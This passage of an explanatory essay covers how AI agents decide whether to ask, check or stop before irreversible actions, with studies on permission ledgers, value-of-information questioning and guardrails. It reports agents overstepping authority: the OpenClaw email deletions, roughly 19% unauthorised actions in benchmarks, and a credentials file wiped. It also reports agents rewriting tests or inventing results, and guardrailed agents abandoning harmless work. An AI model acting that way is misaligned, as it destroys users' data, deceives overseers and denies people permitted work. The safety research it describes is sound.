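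A mentor doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan, which is an advantage over a supervisor who watches and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not see that a long sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to take those actions. But a mentor who takes over halfway has to start from whatever the agent has already done, such as a half-finished deletion.

These models also assume that the mentor answers at once. If the disk in the deletion example will fill up within the hour and the owner replies the next day, asking has the same effect as declining to act. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, an online essay by Kosoy, considers a mentor who is too slow to stop a disaster already under way. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each hour until someone finds the right fix. An advisor who needs 500 hours of trial and error has less than a 1%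 chance of success, whereas an agent that finds the fix in five hours has a 95% chance. Kosoy proves that an agent can learn enough from such an advisor to succeed almost certainly where the advisor alone would almost certainly fail. The proof requires that the advisor not make the situation much worse during the danger, and that its judgement be fully sound only afterwards.

If no mentor is available, the agent can decline unfamiliar cases, as Liaw and Plaut's agent does, provided that declining is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the agent might also learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't yet include this kind of learning, and it would help only with dangers that tend to cause minor harm before major harm.

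## Making language-model agents check, ask or stop

The user who gave a language-model agent its job can usually act as its mentor, but the agent doesn't always wait for an answer. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

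The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed everything to fit in the model's working memory. The test inbox was too small to trigger this fault, so the testing did not reveal it.

Before the first deletion, the software could have quickly checked whether Yue had approved it. She had not, so the check would have changed what the agent did. The record of approval has to be kept outside the model's memory, because that memory failed. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record, called a permission ledger. It lists what the agent may do, to which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, can change it. The agent may guess what its user wants, but not whether it has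 permission. If the email program had rejected any delete command without a ledger entry, Yue's emails would have been safe whatever the model remembered.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Nobody has counted how often this happens in everyday use, but several teams have measured it in tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, covers 6,864 runs with four models on 286 tasks. Each task had an authorised way to proceed and an unauthorised one. In one task, an agent was allowed to read a developer forum to fix an error, but it used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs. The researchers built the tasks from situations known to encourage unauthorised actions, so the rate for ordinary work could be much lower.

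Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had behaved well. The rate of unauthorised actions was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, which was not a significant difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about equally often whether or not the unauthorised action would do direct harm, although an agent that weighed possible losses should have been more careful when it would. SmarterArticles reports that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

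*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts such failures by what the agent exceeds: the data it may see, the tools it may use, the scope of the request, or the time it has to act. Yue's agent exceeded its scope, because its job was to make suggestions. *OverAct* (2026) measures the problem by comparing the tools an agent calls with the fewest it needs, so no one has to judge the agent's motives. For example, someone who asks a banking agent for a balance hasn't asked it to open other private records. In more than 90,000 runs with seven models, agents overreached more when requests were vaguer. Randomness in the model's choice of words made little difference, so reducing it is unlikely to help much. A clearer request might help, and the agent can often get one by asking.

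### Computing whether to ask

A rule that the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 90%, ignores the stakes. The original deletion agent is 99.8% sure that the server is a test copy, so under this rule it would run the job without asking, when it should decline.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent estimate what a question is worth, using the standard formula. The language model supplies the probabilities:

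1. It gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each possible question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change after that answer.
3. The program puts these probabilities into the formula and subtracts the cost of asking.
4. The agent asks the question with the highest net value. If none is above zero, it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this method in four domains. The agent had to guess an animal from 100 candidates, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations with patients, recommend a flight to someone whose past choices it had seen, or buy a product from an incomplete description. They compared it with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked when they felt unsure, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.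 In one comparison, the agent using the new method kept asking about a patient for several rounds after the confidence rule would have stopped it.

It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. For the combined animal and medical game, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the scores were:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
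| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The comparison favours the alternatives, because Dong and colleagues picked the best settings for them at each cost, while the new method had no settings to tune. But in the last row, the new method did worse than an agent that never asked, which scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should score at least 0 on average, since it can always choose not to ask, so the new method probably overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

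A wrong answer in these tests earned nothing but did no damage. The results are therefore evidence that the method reduces the number of questions the agent asks, but only indirect evidence that it would prevent a disaster.

### When the user can correct the agent

Sometimes it is more efficient to act first and let the user object. Suppose an agent has understood a request correctly with probability 0.8, the right result is worth 1, and a question or a correction costs the user 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9. Acting at once is worth

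0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.98

so the agent should act. But this assumes that a wrong action does no damage before the correction arrives. If it wiped a live server at a loss of 1,000, acting at once would be worth about −199.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in their method. The agent simulates the user's likely answer to a question and likely correction to an action, then compares asking with acting. On a set of ambiguous questions, letting users correct answers reduced the total number of questions and corrections for this method but increased it for the others.

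They also tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given a few examples of other users, the agent satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The agent also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked, so using the answers well must matter too. But language models played the users in both experiments, and real people may be less patient or less clear.

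The method is dangerous when an agent wrongly believes an action is reversible, because the user's correction will come too late. The deletion agent, for instance, might assume that the server has a working backup. It needs to check this before relying on the user to object to a mistaken deletion.

### Giving the agent better probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separates estimating probabilities from deciding how to act on them. In its simplest test, one of three boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box shrinks the prize by a known fraction. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, matched the reference strategy in 23% of games when it had to estimate how likely each box was to hold the prize. Given the probabilities, it matched the strategy in 94% of games if it could reason before answering, but in only 20% if it could not.

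The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks, where someone first has to estimate the probabilities. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or accept a penalty to look it up, and its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In another, it had to read a data file in an unknown format and could test parts of the format before running its code, also for a penalty. Giving a trained agent the probabilities raised the reward from 0.259 to 0.268. The agent's behaviour changed more than its score did. An agent trained without the probabilities always tested first, however large the penalty, while the agent with probabilities adjusted its testing to the size of the penalty.

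On the factual questions, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.618 on average. A correction fitted to past answers cut this gap to 0.029. That is small enough for deciding whether to look up a fact, but far too large for the deletion job, where the break-even probability of harm is 0.001.

### When in a task to ask

An answer loses value as the agent does work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

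value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. They tested the idea by removing a detail from each task and supplying it at a set point, as if the user had just remembered to mention it. The experiment covered 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs. These are the results for two kinds of missing detail, the goal of the task and the source of its data. The scores are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

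| Test and missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% of the task | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Using online tools: data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Repairing code: goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Repairing code: data source | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the tool-using tasks, agents had to learn the goal almost immediately for it to help much. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their own code-repair results contradict this, because even an answer 90% of the way through raised the success rate well above that of agents that never got one. Each result comes from only 18 to 28 pairings of a task with a model, so the exact figures are uncertain. The evidence strongly supports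 asking early but only weakly supports staying silent late in a task.

Gulati and colleagues also watched three models from late 2025 in 300 sessions where asking was optional. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent should time its checks by when it will take an irreversible action, not by how much of the task is done. Deleting the files may be one command out of fifty, but if the agent learns only afterwards that the server was live, it can't undo the deletion. An agent that settled the goal at the start can still need a second check just before the command, as Yue's agent did.

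### Acting on stored memories

A late check is also useful because facts go out of date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that saved a shipping address sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without checking. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline to send it. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide what to do from a score for the memory alone.

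Their program, AMV-Guard, reviews each action that would change something outside the agent:

1. It lists the facts that the action depends on.
2. It estimates the probability that each is wrong from features such as its age, its source and any conflicting evidence, with a correction learned from past errors.
3. It computes the value of each available check, runs the best one if it is worth its cost, updates the probabilities and repeats.
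4. When no check is worth its cost, it allows the action only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are both within their limits. The expected loss must also be no higher than the cost of declining. Otherwise the agent declines.

Each of the two limits rules out some actions that the other allows. Suppose the limit is 0.5 on expected loss and 0.0001 on the probability of serious harm. An action with a 0.0004 chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of only 0.4, but it exceeds the probability limit. An action with a 0.00005 chance of losing a million is within the probability limit, but its expected loss of 50 is far too high.

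Raising the stakes doesn't always make a check more useful. Suppose a stored fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time and causes no loss, and declining to act causes a loss of 1 unit. If acting on a false fact would cause a loss of less than 2 units, the agent should act whatever the check shows. If the loss would be between 2 and 82 units, it should check and follow the result. Above 82 units, it should decline without checking, because even after a reassuring result, the remaining 1.2% chance that the fact is wrong would make the expected loss from acting greater than 1 unit.

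Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox, a simulation of tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. After the agent had stored its memories, they altered the simulated world so that some of those memories were out of date.

| Policy | Harmful actions | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 0 | 100% |
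| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% |
| AMV with a fixed plan of checks | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% |

Choosing each check based on the last result cut the cost by 33.9% without letting any harmful action through. Checking everything cost more and was more dangerous, probably because some facts had no check and some checks were unreliable. AMV-Guard let through only 17% of the safe actions when it valued checks just one step ahead, but 100% when it could consider pairs of checks. Looking only one step ahead is also why the deletion agent assigned no value to a single 50% check.

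The 0% covers only cases in which the agent had understood its job. When mistakes in planning are included, 7.03% of runs did harm. Wang and colleagues also tested the program's decision rule, without the rest of the system, on a different simulation called AppWorld, where it did worse. It did harm in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% for an agent that always acted, and the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28%. The program's most basic weakness is its reliance on the list of facts in the first step. If nobody lists "this server is not live" as something the deletion depends on, the program never checks it.

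### The cost of blocking

A guardrail that stops harmful actions will also stop some useful ones. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. For each rule, they specified when it applies, what the agent shouldn't do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, an agent whose code fails a test shouldn't rewrite the test to make it pass, unless the user asked for that. It should fix the code and run the test again.

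They gave the rules to Claude Code, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran it three times on each of 100 new tasks. Every task contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unauthorised changes or invented results, fell from 69% to 26.7%, and the share that fully succeeded rose from 21.7% to 35%.

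But in 55 of the 300 runs, the agent did less legitimate work because of the rules. Just over half of those runs also became safer, but the other 25 did not. Often the agent handled the dangerous step correctly and then abandoned harmless steps it could still have done. The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements, although three people assessed every run separately and mostly agreed.

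AgentGuard's rules for irreversible actions are sensible guidance for any developer. Before changing files, the agent should work out exactly which ones the command will affect, preview them, and refuse if the effect is unexpectedly broad. Before a remote action, it should verify the target and its authority to act. SmarterArticles describes a clean-up job, from a study by Yubin Qu and colleagues, in which Claude Code deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a live system's credentials. A preview would have listed the credentials file. But AgentGuard only adds text to the model's instructions and can't block a command. A third of the tasks showed abnormal behaviour both with and without it, so a developer would want the program that executes commands to enforce the most important rules.

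Other guardrails do block actions, but they first have to detect which ones are dangerous. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this on 45 computer tasks with harmless instructions and a hidden hazard. In one, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the easy way also deletes the history of other sites. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. The best guardrail made one of the unsafe runs safe, halted another, and halted one that would have been safe, which left 28 safe completions, 15 unsafe ones and two halted runs.

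That guardrail had classified 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test on single actions, but its accuracy on actions from the hazardous tasks was only 50%. Anyone choosing a guardrail by its average accuracy could therefore badly overestimate the protection it gives.

| Method and test | Harmful or abnormal runs, without and with | Successful runs, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard, ToolSandbox | 68.75%, 7.03% | 68.23%, 73.91% |
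| AMV-Guard's decision rule, AppWorld | 19.5%, 10% | 35.5%, 28% |
| AgentGuard, coding tasks | 69%, 26.7% | 21.7%, 35% |
| Best OSGuard guardrail, computer tasks | 37.8%, 33.3% | 62.2%, 62.2% |

The rows use different definitions of harm, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Safety and success both rose in two of the four tests.

### Steering to a safe alternative

Refusing is no help when the agent is already in a dangerous situation. An agent that refuses to steer a car towards or away from an obstacle will hit it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It estimates how close the system will come to failure if it does its best to recover from here on:

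V = max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure)

If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. The guardrail therefore has to step in early enough that V is still positive after its correction, which means well before the crash. A monitor that checks only the next action will often detect the danger too late for recovery.

In simulated driving, a guardrail that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but this was misleading because stopping ended the simulation. It completed no more journeys than an agent without a guardrail, while a guardrail with a recovery policy completed the most. When the guardrail with a recovery policy did all the driving, it succeeded in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that had access to the simulator's true state. It overestimated its own skill, flagging only 56% of the actions from which it later failed to recover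 as unsafe.

Training such a guardrail requires a simulator of each action's consequences. Developers don't have one for most office work, but often they don't need one because a safer alternative is easy to identify. Yue's agent could have moved emails to a folder instead of deleting them, and the deletion agent could move files to cheap storage. The owner would then have time to notice a mistake and undo it.

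### How to judge an agent

An agent that declines everything has a harm rate of zero, so Wang and colleagues report, alongside each harm figure, how often actions go ahead. Anyone testing an agent should do the same. For the deletion agent, the two basic numbers are the share of live servers it wipes and the share of test copies it needlessly leaves alone, which would be 0% and 100% if it always declined.

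The way testers combine repeated attempts also affects an agent's score. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds is reasonable for code that someone will review, but for an irreversible action, all three have to be safe. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of going well, the agent scores 78% by the first standard and 6% by the second.

Questions are harder to score. Counting the share of questions whose answers changed what the agent did undervalues questions about rare disasters. If there is a 0.0005 chance that the server is live, an owner who is always right would change the agent's decision once in 2,000 jobs. Asking would still be worth 0.5 per job, half as much as the job itself, before subtracting the value of the owner's time. A better measure is the total loss avoided minus the value of the users' time, which testers can estimate by running the same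 tasks with and without the questions. Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better results. In Gulati and colleagues' optional sessions, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Average calibration error is nearly useless for judging how well an agent predicts rare events. Suppose 0.2% of servers are live and an agent gives every server a 0.00001 probability of being live. Its average error is about 0.002, far lower than the 0.029 that Ding and colleagues achieved, but it is so overconfident that it would run every job unchecked. A tester should collect the cases in which the agent put the risk below 0.1% and count how many went wrong.

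Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so, as noted earlier, 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700. An owner who wants a safe run of 1,000 jobs needs a failure rate of one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 failure-free trials to support.

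The trials also have to be independent. Wang and colleagues saw no harmful approvals in 1,800 ToolSandbox runs, but these were 600 cases run three times each with different random observations. Putting the rate below 0.17% assumes that all 1,800 runs are independent. If the repeats add little information, the limit is closer to 0.5%, and it applies only to cases like those in the simulation.

Testing the dangerous cases directly takes far fewer jobs than waiting for them to come up at random. If 0.2% of servers are live, showing that the agent wipes a live server in fewer than one in 50,000 jobs would take about 150,000 randomly chosen jobs. Instead, testers could give it 300 copies of live servers. If it wipes none, its failure rate on live servers is below about 1%, and multiplying by 0.2% gives the same one in 50,000. This works only if the 0.2% is right and the copies are as hard to recognise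 as the live servers the agent will meet, not made easier by obvious labels.
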